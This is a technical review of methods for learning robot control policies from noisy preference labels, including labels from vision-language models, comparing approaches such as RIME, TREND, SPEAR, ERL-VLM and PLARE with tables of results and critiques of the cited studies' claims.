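RIME did better on every task at 30% errors, but its filter didn't remove the need for more labels. Cheng and colleagues allowed two to four times as many labels at this error rate as at rates below 20%. When they kept the number of labels fixed, RIME's success rate at hammering fell from 47% with 10% errors to 2% with 30%. By the formula for near ties, going from 10% to 30% errors should require four times as many labels, and with that many at 30% errors, the success rate was 59%. This is weak evidence for the formula at best, because results on this task varied enormously between runs.

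On Walker with 30% errors, the score fell from 741 to 457 without the warm start and to 492 without the lower threshold. Without label flipping, it fell only to 693.

Cheng and colleagues designed the filter for errors that are equally likely on every pair. Most labels for every kind of pair are then right, and the reward model can learn from them which labels are suspect. The blind spot breaks this assumption because its wrong labels all agree. The reward model learns them as easily as any other pattern, and the filter keeps them. If a second teacher labelled a few of those pairs correctly, the filter would probably discard or flip the correct labels.

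One of their tests suggests that the filter can work despite errors that aren't uniform. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach Hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward written by experts, and people's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Hopper still learned to do several backflips in a row with RIME, and did much better than with PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between real and simulated human errors needs more study, and Li and colleagues took up that question in their January 2026 tests.

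### Three reward models that check each other

A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead uses three reward models with different starting parameters. In each batch, every model selects the 60% of labels that best fit its predictions, and the next model trains on them. The first model trains on the third model's selection.

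On a hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, this raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. By the formula for near ties, 60 labels with 20% errors contain about five times as much information as 100 labels with 40% errors. The real gain is probably smaller, because the models already agreed with the remaining labels. Letting each model choose its own labels also beat PEBBLE, but by a smaller margin.

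TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy starts by imitating them instead of exploring, and keeps imitating them to some extent throughout training. With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks that Huang and colleagues tried. They tested the parts separately on the button task, where PEBBLE failed completely, the three reward models without a demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%.

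Much of TREND's tolerance for label errors therefore comes from its demonstrations, which don't depend on the labels. Demonstrations are easy to get if a person can guide the robot's arm or a controller for the task already exists, but no demonstration was available for Hopper's backflip.

Huang and colleagues also tried labels from a real model, Gemini-1.5-Flash. On the drawer task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. With these labels, RL-VLM-F succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration added, and TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. RL-VLM-F had done much better on this task in its original tests, but those used the same starting positions for the arm and the goal every time, while Huang and colleagues varied them. On the hammer and button tasks, Gemini's noise rate was as high as 50%, and both methods performed poorly.

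## Do the errors real models make harm learning more than random errors?

The poor results that Huang and colleagues got from RL-VLM-F with Gemini's labels don't show whether a model's errors harm learning more than random ones. Testing that requires training one policy on the model's labels and another on labels with the same share of random errors.

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in January 2026, using a vision-language model on two tasks. They also ran a much larger set of experiments with a scripted teacher that made several kinds of artificial error. The results depend on the task and on whether the learning algorithm tries to filter out wrong labels.

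### Kinds of artificial error

The scripted teacher picks a winner even when two clips are almost equal. Li and colleagues then reverse a chosen share of its answers, either at random or according to one of several kinds of feature-dependent noise:

- Similarity noise affects pairs of clips that are alike. In one version, the probability of an error is min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the numbers that describe the two clips. At a distance of 2 the teacher is wrong a quarter of the time, and at 1 or less it is always wrong. In the experiments, a cut-off distance sets the overall error rate. Li and colleagues also measured the distance between compressed versions of the clips, which they made with a network called a variational autoencoder (VAE).
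- Feature-magnitude noise depends on the size of one feature, such as the torque at a robot's joints. If Δ is the average torque in clip A minus the average in clip B, the probability of an error is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = β · log(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ) and β is a scaling constant.
- Margin noise affects pairs that the reward model itself can barely separate. The program reverses the answers for which |R(A) − R(B)| is smallest.
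- Adversarial noise targets RIME's filter. It reverses the answers for which the wrong label best fits the reward model's current prediction, since RIME is least likely to notice those.
- Hybrid noise gives each pair a score, α·f + (1 − α)·u, and reverses the answers with the highest scores. Here f measures similarity or feature magnitude, u measures the reward model's uncertainty, and α sets the balance between them.

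Li and colleagues treat a real model's errors as one more kind, which has no formula.

The feature-magnitude formula doesn't quite match its description. Swapping the two clips changes the sign of Δ, so an error probability of 0.8 becomes 0.2. But Li and colleagues assume elsewhere that the order of the clips doesn't matter.

### Results with RIME

Three of the tasks came from DMControl, a standard set of simulated bodies. They were walking with Walker, walking with Quadruped, and running with HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged body. The other three, from Meta-World, were pressing a button, hammering a nail and Sweep Into. Li and colleagues reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers and trained five policies for each combination. The label budget ranged from 1,000 for Walker and HalfCheetah to 80,000 for hammering.

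Their main experiments used RIME. On the DMControl tasks, they tested eight kinds of feature-dependent noise: two kinds of similarity noise, three hybrids, and one of each other type. The table shows how many of the eight led to a lower average return than uniform noise at the same error rate.

| Task | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
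| HalfCheetah | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Quadruped | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Share of all comparisons | 83% | 46% | 75% | 67% |

Feature-dependent noise usually harmed learning more than uniform noise, but this varied widely by task. It was worse in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah but only 11 of 32 on Walker.

Label errors sometimes reduced returns severely on HalfCheetah. With 30% of labels wrong, the average return was 473 under uniform noise and 182 under margin noise. With 40% wrong, it was 309 under uniform noise and 2 under margin noise.

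Many of the other gaps could be due to chance. On Quadruped with 10% errors, the average return under uniform noise was 575, with a standard deviation of 270 across the five runs. The lowest of the eight other averages was 326, and even that gap is less than two standard errors.

The eight comparisons in each cell of the table also share the same five uniform-noise runs. If those runs happened to go well, all eight kinds of feature-dependent noise would look worse by comparison. This may partly explain the dip at 20%. On Quadruped, the return under uniform noise fell only from 328 to 313 between 20% and 30% errors, but the number of kinds that did worse than uniform noise rose from four to eight.

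The hybrids look especially harmful. One of them gave the lowest average return in 10 of the 12 combinations of DMControl task and error rate. But for the hybrid based on feature magnitude, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and kept the most damaging one for each task and error rate. This exaggerates the harm, because the lowest of several averages is usually low partly by chance. If five values of α were equally harmful and each average had a standard error of 70 points, the lowest would, on average, be about 80 points below the true value. On Walker with 20% errors, this hybrid was the only kind of noise that did worse than uniform noise, by 73 points.

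Li and colleagues tested five kinds of feature-dependent noise on Meta-World. Average returns were lower with these than with uniform noise in all 15 comparisons with 10% errors, 10 of 15 with 20%, 13 of 15 with 30% and 11 of 15 with 40%, although Li and colleagues count only eight at 20% in their summary. Feature-magnitude noise was often less harmful than uniform noise, but the other four kinds were more harmful in 45 of 48 comparisons.

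### Results without a filter

RIME's filter is meant for uniform noise, so these comparisons partly test the filter. Li and colleagues also ran three methods that don't filter labels: PEBBLE, SURF (which adds labels made by its own reward model), and RUNE (which encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree).

The table compares RIME with PEBBLE on two Meta-World tasks. The figures are average returns, and the hybrid is the one based on similarity.

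| Kind of error | Hammer, 10% errors: RIME | Hammer, 10% errors: PEBBLE | Button, 30% errors: RIME | Button, 30% errors: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4,058 | 2,478 | 2,782 | 259 |
| Similarity | 1,378 | 2,002 | 1,306 | 744 |
| Margin | 2,568 | 2,255 | 865 | 518 |
| Hybrid | 1,748 | 1,925 | 1,124 | 513 |
| Feature magnitude | 3,369 | 2,450 | 3,477 | 290 |

On the button task, uniform noise was the most harmful kind for PEBBLE and the second least harmful for RIME. Across the three Meta-World tasks, these four kinds of feature-dependent noise hurt learning more than uniform noise in 37 of 48 comparisons with RIME, but in only 12 of 48 with PEBBLE.

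Part of the difference between PEBBLE and RIME is a floor effect. If uniform noise already makes PEBBLE fail, other errors can't do much more harm. But the methods still differed with 10% errors, when PEBBLE was still learning. Feature-dependent noise was more harmful than uniform noise in 4 of 12 comparisons with PEBBLE and in all 12 with RIME. The two methods differed less on DMControl. The seven kinds of noise tested with both methods were more harmful than uniform noise in 48 of 84 comparisons with PEBBLE and 58 of 84 with RIME.

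Similarity noise is especially relevant because it resembles many of the errors that real models make. In the Meta-World results for PEBBLE, it did less harm than uniform noise in 10 of 12 comparisons, which supports the idea that errors on similar pairs are less harmful. With RIME, it did more harm than uniform noise in 10 of 12. RIME probably removes many of the random errors but is less effective against errors on similar pairs, because its reward model's predictions for those pairs are also uncertain.

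RIME's filter may even have done harm. When similarity noise made 10% of labels wrong on the hammer task, RIME's average return was lower than that of each of the three methods without a filter, but its five runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues say that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME looks better when judged by their final average returns. Of the 32 combinations of noise type and error rate on each task, another method had a higher return in 26 (81%) on HalfCheetah, 16 (50%) on Walker and 9 (28%) on Quadruped. A filter designed for random errors can therefore still be worth using when the errors aren't random, although on HalfCheetah it usually wasn't.

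### Labels from a real model

Li and colleagues collected real labels for CartPole and Meta-World's Soccer from three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The prompts followed RL-VLM-F's, and the program again dropped any pair on which the model was unsure. Li and colleagues measured each model's error rate, then compared a policy trained on its labels with one trained on labels with uniform errors at the same rate. CartPole returns are negative, and closer to zero is better.

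| Task | Model size | Noise rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the policy trained with the 7B model's labels learned to balance the pole fairly well, while the policy trained with random errors failed completely. The model made most of its errors on pairs of similar images. In one such pair, the pole leaned right in one image and left in the other, at almost the same angle.

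But policies trained with uniform errors scored higher in four of the six comparisons, including the other two on CartPole. With 7% errors, the policy trained on the 32B model's labels scored −158, compared with −22 for uniform errors. The 32B model's errors may have been more harmful than random ones, but Li and colleagues ran the two larger models with only one seed. Even with only 0.8% errors from either source, the returns differed by a factor of two, so some of these gaps are probably due to chance.

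Discarding the pairs the model was unsure about complicates the comparison. If the model skipped many of the closest pairs but the uniform-noise teacher labelled them, the two policies learned from different pairs as well as different errors.

Soccer is even harder to interpret because none of the policies solved the task. The returns only measure how badly each policy failed, and they don't follow label accuracy. The 72B model made fewer errors than the 32B model, but its policy scored 85, while the 32B model's policy scored 301.

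Some of the errors on Soccer were also more serious than confusing similar images. In one published example, the ball was in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and preferred the other image. If a model does this often, the reward will be lower for scoring than for leaving the ball in front of the goal. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's errors resemble similarity noise, but this error came from failing to detect the ball.

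The CartPole result therefore shows that a policy can learn well from labels with a very high noise rate if the errors fall on certain pairs, but it doesn't establish that real models' errors are generally less harmful than random ones.

### Leaving out the pairs most likely to be wrong

Li and colleagues also tested a simple remedy for errors that follow a pattern. If the teacher errs mostly on similar clips, the reward model can give labels on such clips less weight or ignore them. They added this to RIME and ran it on Walker with similarity noise.

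One version uses a known noise rate. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the program drops the 30% of pairs whose two members are most alike and trains on the rest. This beat ordinary RIME at every noise rate. The other version, for when the noise rate is unknown, keeps only the half of the pairs whose members are least alike. This helped when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong. At 10%, keeping half of 1,000 labels would discard at least 400 correct ones.

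The remedy requires knowing what kind of mistakes the teacher makes, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a strict assumption. In their simulation, similarity noise affected exactly the pairs that were most alike, so dropping those pairs removed nearly all the errors. A real model's errors don't follow such a simple rule. In Soccer, the ball takes up a small part of the picture, so two images can be almost identical even though only one shows a goal. Dropping similar pairs would remove this important comparison. It would also keep any wrong labels on images that look very different, such as those in which the model fails to detect the ball.

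The experiment shows that RIME failed to remove many of these errors, since training on half the labels sometimes worked better than training on all the labels RIME accepted.

### Had nobody explored the question?

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's label noise affects policy learning. They trained policies on comparisons from four language models of very different quality and proposed a way to limit the harm from errors. More than a year later, Li and colleagues still wrote that the influence of this noise on policy learning "has not been explored".

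Three of their tasks were grid games in which an agent has to reach a green square. In the harder versions, the agent has to find the right keys to one or two locked doors that block the way. The language model read descriptions of two consecutive situations and answered whether the change was good. Lin and colleagues collected 2,500 to 6,000 of these comparisons per game and fitted a reward model to them. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the language model's labels, followed by the accuracy of the reward model.

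| Game | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked doors | 69%, 77% | 76%, 89% | 93%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
| One locked door | 54%, 55% | 65%, 74% | 89%, 97% | 98%, 98% |
| Two locked doors | 58%, 66% | 60%, 66% | 90%, 96% | 99%, 99% |

The reward model was usually more accurate than the labels it learned from, so some of the errors must have averaged out. In the one-door game, 11% of Llama-3 70B's labels were wrong, but the reward model trained on them got only 3% of its rankings wrong. The reward model was hardly more accurate than the labels when they were close to guesses.

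The policies learned all three games with labels from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B. They failed to learn either game with locked doors when the labels came from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B. In the one-door game, the policies learned when 11% of the labels were wrong but failed when 35% were.

Lin and colleagues' remedy changes how the agent uses the reward model. Usually the agent's reward is the score S of its current situation. They instead reward the change in score from one step to the next:

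$$r_t = S(s_t) - S(s_{t-1})$$

They also ask the language model the same question several times. If its answers are evenly split, training moves the two scores closer together, so the reward for that step is close to zero. The agent then gets no guidance on that step, which is better than wrong guidance.

One experiment in the two-door game used labels with random errors to test how much repetition helps. When the labels were only 60% accurate, collecting ten answers per pair raised the return from 0 to nearly the best possible. This makes sense if the errors are independent, because ten answers then give the right majority on 63% of pairs, the wrong majority on 17%, and a tie on the rest.

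A real model may make the same mistake every time, as GPT-4o-mini often did when Tu and colleagues reversed the order of the trajectories. But some of Mixtral's errors were evidently inconsistent, because when Lin and colleagues asked it about each pair five times, policies trained with their method learned faster and reached higher returns in all four tasks tested.

Lin and colleagues' method worked less well on Hopper with weaker models, and with labels from Mixtral and Llama-3 8B it did worse than the usual reward. The prompt asked the models to compare Hopper's speed, because Hopper has to move forward without falling over. Lin and colleagues say that the weaker models encouraged it to go faster instead of simply moving forward. Asking the models again wouldn't fix this, because a model that misunderstands the goal will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

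Two other studies that Li and colleagues cite also measured both label errors and the resulting policies. When Tu and colleagues trained PEBBLE directly on GPT-4o-mini's labels, the policy performed poorly throughout. Checking each pair in both orders improved the labels and the policy, but the policy still didn't achieve the goal. In these experiments, a better policy also produces pairs that are easier to compare, so label accuracy can improve because the policy has improved.

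The other study, by Huang and colleagues, comes close to comparing real and random errors directly in its drawer experiment. TREND did about as well with Gemini's labels as with scripted labels that had a slightly higher rate of random errors. Gemini's errors therefore did no obvious extra harm, though TREND also learned from demonstrations, which may have hidden a difference. The comparison is also inexact because Gemini compared images and could abstain, while the scripted teacher compared clips and always answered.

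*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar problem without preference labels, using rewards based on how well an agent's behaviour matches a written instruction. Agents trained on these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The paper found that rewarding behaviour that fails the instruction does more harm than failing to reward behaviour that follows it, so two rewards can be wrong equally often and have quite different effects.

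By 2025, some researchers were designing systems to correct or tolerate label errors. *Preference VLM* (2025) sends labels it identifies as unreliable to people for correction. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to make the policy less sensitive to wrong labels. The best dropout rate differed between tasks, probably because the amount of label noise and its effect differed too.

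The claim that nobody had explored the question was therefore wrong. Li and colleagues did add a systematic comparison of many kinds of error at the same rates, and trained policies with random errors at the rates they measured for a real model. The earlier studies had not matched error rates in this way. In June 2026, Müller and Kudenko also trained policies with labels at several fixed accuracies, but used random errors.

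### Are smaller teachers just as good?

Li and colleagues also say that the 7B model led to faster learning on CartPole than the larger models, and suggest that smaller, noisier teachers can sometimes give more effective feedback. They compare this with a finding from language-model training that stronger models aren't always better teachers.

The evidence for this is weak. The larger models had only one seed each, so a single slow run could produce the same pattern. The final returns on CartPole are also evidence against it, since they improved from −201 to −158 to −46 as the model grew. The experiment does support the claim that a small model can be good enough for an easy task, even when its noise rate seems too high.

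Other studies generally find that better labellers produce better policies. Chen and colleagues changed only the vision-language model in their system, using Gemini-2.0, Phi-3.5 or MiniCPM-o 2.6, and found that the policies' performance broadly followed the accuracy of the labels. In Lin and colleagues' games, the two weaker models failed where the two stronger ones succeeded. One of the stronger models was the open-weight Llama-3 70B, so success didn't require a proprietary model.

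Tu and colleagues found the same on the drawer task, where GPT-4o gave more accurate labels and better policies than GPT-4o-mini and called more pairs equal instead of guessing. They still recommend the smaller model because GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much per token. A laboratory could ask GPT-4o-mini about 20 times for the price of one answer from GPT-4o, but repeated answers would help only with mistakes that change from one answer to the next.

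## Which methods limit the harm from wrong labels?

Asking a model the same question several times removes mistakes that change from one answer to the next, and filters such as RIME's and TREND's remove labels that don't fit the reward model's predictions. Neither helps much when the model makes the same mistake every time. Other methods change which pairs the model compares, what kind of judgement it gives, how the policy learns from the labels, or how much the policy depends on them. Some of these can handle consistent mistakes, but only by using accurate information from another source.

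### Ask about pairs the model can judge

Vision-language models abstain most often and make most of their mistakes on pairs of images that look alike. SPEAR, the method from Wu and colleagues, therefore predicts, before submitting a pair, whether the model will answer.

A small neural network predicts whether the vision-language model will answer or abstain. Its input describes how the two images differ, both overall and in local details such as whether the gripper is open. The result of each query gives the network another example to learn from. The network has to keep learning throughout the policy's training, since the changing policy produces new kinds of images.

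SPEAR gives each candidate pair a score:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = D(A,B) \times I(A,B)$$

D is the predicted probability of an answer, and I is how much a label is expected to teach the reward model. I equals the uncertainty of the average prediction over several plausible reward models minus the average uncertainty of their separate predictions. Suppose one reward model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, while each separate prediction has 0.47 bits, so I is 0.53 bits. If both reward models predict 50%, I is zero because their predictions agree.

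A pair with I = 0.53 and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.11. A less informative pair, with I = 0.30 and a 90% chance, scores 0.27, so SPEAR would submit the second pair first. SPEAR also avoids filling a batch with near-duplicates.

Wu and colleagues measured the savings on the drawer-opening task, using the open-weight InternVL3-78B as the labeller for both methods. The table shows what each method needed to reach a 30% success rate.

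| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs submitted | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Usable labels | 729 | 676 |
| Time per pair | 29.9 seconds | 31.4 seconds |
| Total time | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

SPEAR submitted 41% fewer pairs but needed only 7% fewer usable labels, so most of the saving came from avoiding abstentions rather than from learning more from each label. SPEAR's total hours include about 45 minutes for training the network that predicts abstentions. Labelling and that training account for all the hours in the table, so the table seems to omit simulator time.

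SPEAR also did much better by the end of training. The table gives success rates over the last tenth of training on six Meta-World tasks. The last column shows Text2Reward, an earlier method in which a model writes the reward as code instead of making comparisons.

| Task | SPEAR | RL-VLM-F | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 86.4% | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| Close drawer | 100.0% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
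| Press button from above | 67.0% | 17.9% | 53.7% |
| Push ball into goal | 95.1% | 75.4% | 8.9% |
| Close door | 100.0% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Open window | 84.9% | 69.2% | 87.7% |
| Average | 88.9% | 65.1% | 63.4% |

SPEAR's average is 23.8 percentage points higher than RL-VLM-F's, but only part of that gain comes from better questions. SPEAR also starts training with a warm-up reward, a program similar to Text2Reward's that can use only quantities a real robot could measure, such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. This reward gets the arm to approach the object, so that the early images show progress to compare. When the return under this reward stops improving, SPEAR switches to the reward learned from preferences. It also lets a random policy take over for part of some episodes, to keep the behaviour varied.

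Wu and colleagues turned off the warm-up reward for the comparison at 30% success, so that reward can't explain those savings. They also tested the parts of the method separately, using a program that imitated the labeller. On the drawer task, the final success rate was 14.0% with pairs chosen at random, 21.0% with the pairs that had the highest I, 69.7% with the pairs most likely to get an answer, and 80.7% with pairs chosen by the combined score.

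In a separate test of exploration, the success rate was 24.8% with neither the warm-up reward nor the random policy, 67.0% with only the warm-up reward, 73.6% with only the random policy, and 88.3% with both. Choosing good pairs and exploring well both seem necessary, and neither fully explains the higher average.

The imitation labeller probably makes the selection method look better than it is. The labeller's errors and abstentions depend only on how close the two true returns are, so avoiding close pairs avoids nearly all of its mistakes. A real model may also mislabel pairs whose returns are far apart, for example by missing a ball that is plainly in the goal.

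SPEAR's network predicts whether the vision-language model will answer, not whether the answer will be right. If the model answers almost every question, as Ovis2 did in Müller and Kudenko's tests, the network has no useful pattern to learn. If the model confidently misjudges some kind of pair, SPEAR may even submit more pairs of that kind. Because SPEAR avoids similar pairs, the reward model also gets few labels on fine differences, such as whether a drawer is almost or fully open.

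For the physical robot, Wu and colleagues ran a much smaller labeller, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, on a local workstation. Learning to open the drawer took about 5.6 hours of robot time, not counting labelling and manual resets. The arm sometimes pushed too hard on the handle during exploration, so Wu and colleagues restricted where it could move and added a small penalty for movements that an obstacle blocked.

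The paper reports that the policies for all three tasks converged, but it gives no success rates and includes no robot experiments with another method. The experiment shows that a small open-weight model can provide the labels for learning on real hardware, but not how much the selection method contributed.

### Ask for ratings instead of comparisons

ERL-VLM, the method in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, has a vision-language model rate one image or one short stretch of behaviour at a time, for example as bad, average or good. This avoids forcing a choice between two equally bad attempts. Each query needs half as many images as a pairwise comparison, and there are no "unsure" answers to discard.

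When Wang and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 1, probably too many of the scores were 0 for the reward model to learn from them. ERL-VLM had the same problem early in training, when nearly every attempt is bad. To address it, the method includes examples of every rating in each training batch and gives rare ratings more weight.

They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which is simply the distance between the predicted probability and the label. For a comparison, let P be the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the better option. The loss is 1 − P when the label is right and P when it is wrong. If a share e of the labels flips at random, the average loss is

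$$(1-e)(1-P) + eP = e + (1-2e)(1-P)$$

The first e is constant, and the rest is the loss for clean labels multiplied by 1 − 2e. So as long as fewer than half the labels flip, the predictions that minimise the loss with clean labels also minimise it with noisy ones. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its best prediction moves towards 50% as the noise rate rises.

The gradients with respect to the reward gap show the same difference. At a gap of 2, where P is 0.88, the gradient from a wrong label is about seven times as large as that from a right one under cross-entropy. Under the mean absolute error, both gradients have size P(1 − P), or about 0.105, so four right labels easily outweigh one wrong one.

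The disadvantage of the mean absolute error is that it corrects the reward model's own mistakes more slowly. If the model gives the better option a probability of only 0.02, the gradient from a correct label with respect to the reward difference has a size of 0.98 under cross-entropy but only about 0.02 under the mean absolute error.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result for any number of possible labels. With three ratings, up to two-thirds of the labels can be wrong, provided the errors are random and equally likely to produce either wrong rating. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for giving other losses this resistance to uniform noise.

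The guarantee is weaker when the error rate depends on the pair. For two labels, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry's theorem requires a flip rate below one half for every pair. It then limits the remaining error to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-2e_{\max}}$$

where ρ is the lowest loss possible with clean labels and e_max is the highest flip rate for any pair. If ρ is 0.05 and the worst pairs flip 45% of the time, the limit is 0.5, which is the loss from predicting 50% for every pair. If a model is wrong more than half the time on some kind of pair, the theorem offers no protection at all.

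ERL-VLM used Gemini-1.5-Pro to rate behaviour on three Meta-World tasks and on 20 household tasks in a simulated kitchen, which were grouped into four types. It did better than the other model-based methods on two of the Meta-World tasks and all four types of household task. On the third Meta-World task, opening a drawer, it did about as well as RL-VLM-F.

RL-VLM-F failed almost completely in the kitchen, where each method could make 1,500 queries, or 75 per task. Ratings may be especially useful when labels are this scarce, because each rating places an attempt on the same scale as all the others. But each result comes from only three training runs, and the kitchen agents started with three human demonstrations per task.

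Changing the loss helped ERL-VLM more than balancing the ratings did, and label smoothing didn't help. Two rating levels worked best for sweeping a cube into a hole, where the cube is either in or out, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Four levels made results worse on both tasks.

The errors don't look very random. When the researchers had Gemini rate the same expert attempts ten times, its ratings agreed with the task's definition of success 90% of the time for sweeping, 65% for the drawer and 67% for soccer. The accuracy varied by only about four percentage points between repetitions. This suggests that many of the drawer and soccer mistakes recur every time, although the researchers take it as reassuring. The theorem for random flips doesn't cover recurring mistakes. Some mistakes may reflect a different definition of success, since the simulator counts the drawer as open beyond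 a fixed distance that Gemini wasn't given.

On a physical robot arm, ERL-VLM opened a drawer in 60% of attempts. A policy that imitated the same 50 human demonstrations succeeded in 23%, and a policy trained with a reward only at the end of each demonstration succeeded in 37%. The researchers did not test pairwise labels on the robot, so these results don't show that ratings worked better than pairwise labels there.

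### Why changing the loss doesn't always help

Using the mean absolute error as the loss did not help Müller and Kudenko, perhaps because Ovis2 often chose the second image. Their program puts each pair in random order, so when Ovis2 chooses by position, it picks the better image half the time. For those pairs, the error rate e is 0.5 and 1 − 2e is zero, so no loss can recover a preference from the labels.

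Cross-entropy also did less harm in Müller and Kudenko's system than it might elsewhere. Contradictory labels make it shrink the differences between the values learned for images, but the system uses those values only as hints about which situations are better. The values need to be in the right order, but the size of the differences matters little.

### Train the policy directly on the labels

PLARE, from *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*, trains the policy directly on the preferences. This avoids the errors a reward model can add to those in the labels, and the errors that can arise when the training algorithm estimates future rewards from that model.

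It uses an existing method called contrastive preference learning. For each clip, the program adds up how likely the current policy would be to take the actions that the clip shows:

$$S(A) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, γ is the discount applied to later steps, and α is a scaling constant. The program then puts S into a Bradley-Terry formula in place of the sum of rewards. If the label prefers A to B, it compares the two scores as

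$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)} + e^{\lambda S(B)}}$$

where λ adjusts the weight of the losing clip. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other. A wrong label therefore has a direct effect, because it makes the policy favour the actions from the worse clip.

PLARE learns from recordings and never acts in the environment during training. It was trained on four Meta-World tasks, with 2,500 recorded episodes per task, about half of them successful. For each task, Gemini compared 10,000 pairs of clips, using the first, middle and last frame of each clip. The labelling took about ten hours.

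The table gives the accuracy of Gemini's labels, then the success rates of PLARE, RL-VLM-F with the same labels, and contrastive preference learning with labels from the true reward.

| Task | Label accuracy | PLARE | RL-VLM-F | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 70.0% | 84.9% | 67.4% | 87.0% |
| Sweep Into | 69.4% | 65.5% | 65.1% | 84.0% |
| Slide plate | 80.7% | 58.7% | 49.0% | 57.0% |
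| Open door | 70.0% | 70.9% | 65.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 72.5% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 78.3% |

Imitating all the recordings, good and bad, gave an average success rate of 51.9%, so Gemini's labels clearly helped.

The drawer and door results show how poorly a noise rate can predict the harm from wrong labels. Gemini was wrong on 30% of the labels for both tasks. Compared with true labels, its labels lowered success by about 2 percentage points on the drawer and 14 on the door. Chance could explain some of the difference, since each figure comes from only four training runs, but the difference also fits the idea that the harm depends on which pairs are mislabeled.

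To protect against bad labels, PLARE discards ties and uses dropout to make it harder for the policy network to memorise individual labels.

Dropping ties raised average success on every task, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The gain was largest on the plate task, where Gemini had labeled 35.5% of the pairs as ties. On the drawer task, where it had labeled only 3.0% as ties, success still rose from 80.0% to 82.1%, but this gain is within the normal variation between runs.

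The evidence for dropout is weaker. At dropout rates of 10%, 25%, 40% and 50%, success on the drawer task was 80.0%, 82.1%, 84.9% and 79.5%, respectively. On the door task, it was 67.2%, 70.9%, 66.2% and 62.2%. Moderate dropout looks useful, but the researchers did not include a run without dropout for comparison.

The researchers also used the best dropout rate for each task in their main results, which favours PLARE. With 25% dropout on every task, PLARE would average 68.7% instead of 70.0%, still well above RL-VLM-F's 61.7%. RL-VLM-F was designed for an agent that collects new experience, and the researchers say its reward model would need more tuning to work well on recordings.

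PLARE took 0.4 hours to train on a gaming graphics card, compared with 1.3 hours for RL-VLM-F. In tests on a physical robot arm, with 1,000 comparisons of 100 recorded episodes, PLARE had the highest success rates at picking up a banana and opening a drawer, though each method made only ten attempts per task.

PLARE's main limitation is that it needs recordings that already include many successful attempts. A person controlled the arm for the real-robot recordings, and about 60% of them were successful. If every recorded attempt had failed, comparing them could identify the better failures but couldn't show the policy how to finish the task.

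### Get better labels for the doubtful pairs

Dropout and different losses can reduce the effect of wrong labels, but they don't correct them. PrefVLM, the system in *Preference VLM*, gets some correct labels from people.

PrefVLM's main labeller is LIV, a small model that scores how well an image matches a written description but can't answer questions in text. PrefVLM adds up LIV's scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred.

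1. A filter based on RIME's sorts LIV's labels into ones to keep, ones to flip and uncertain ones.
2. The program sends a sample of the uncertain pairs to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the human labels and the machine labels that passed the filter.
4. Two small sets of extra layers on top of LIV also learn from the human labels, which adapts LIV to the task. The original model stays unchanged.
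5. The adapted image layers also learn to predict which action the robot took between two consecutive images. This needs no labels and helps LIV follow the effects of the robot's movements.

Policies trained on LIV's original labels had no meaningful success on any of the five Meta-World tasks, and neither did policies that used LIV's scores directly as rewards. The filter did not fix this, because the reward model had learned from bad labels and its disagreement with a label was no longer a sign that the label was wrong.

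PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. PrefVLM asks people to label the uncertain pairs. When it sent them random pairs instead, it performed worse, but still better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels.

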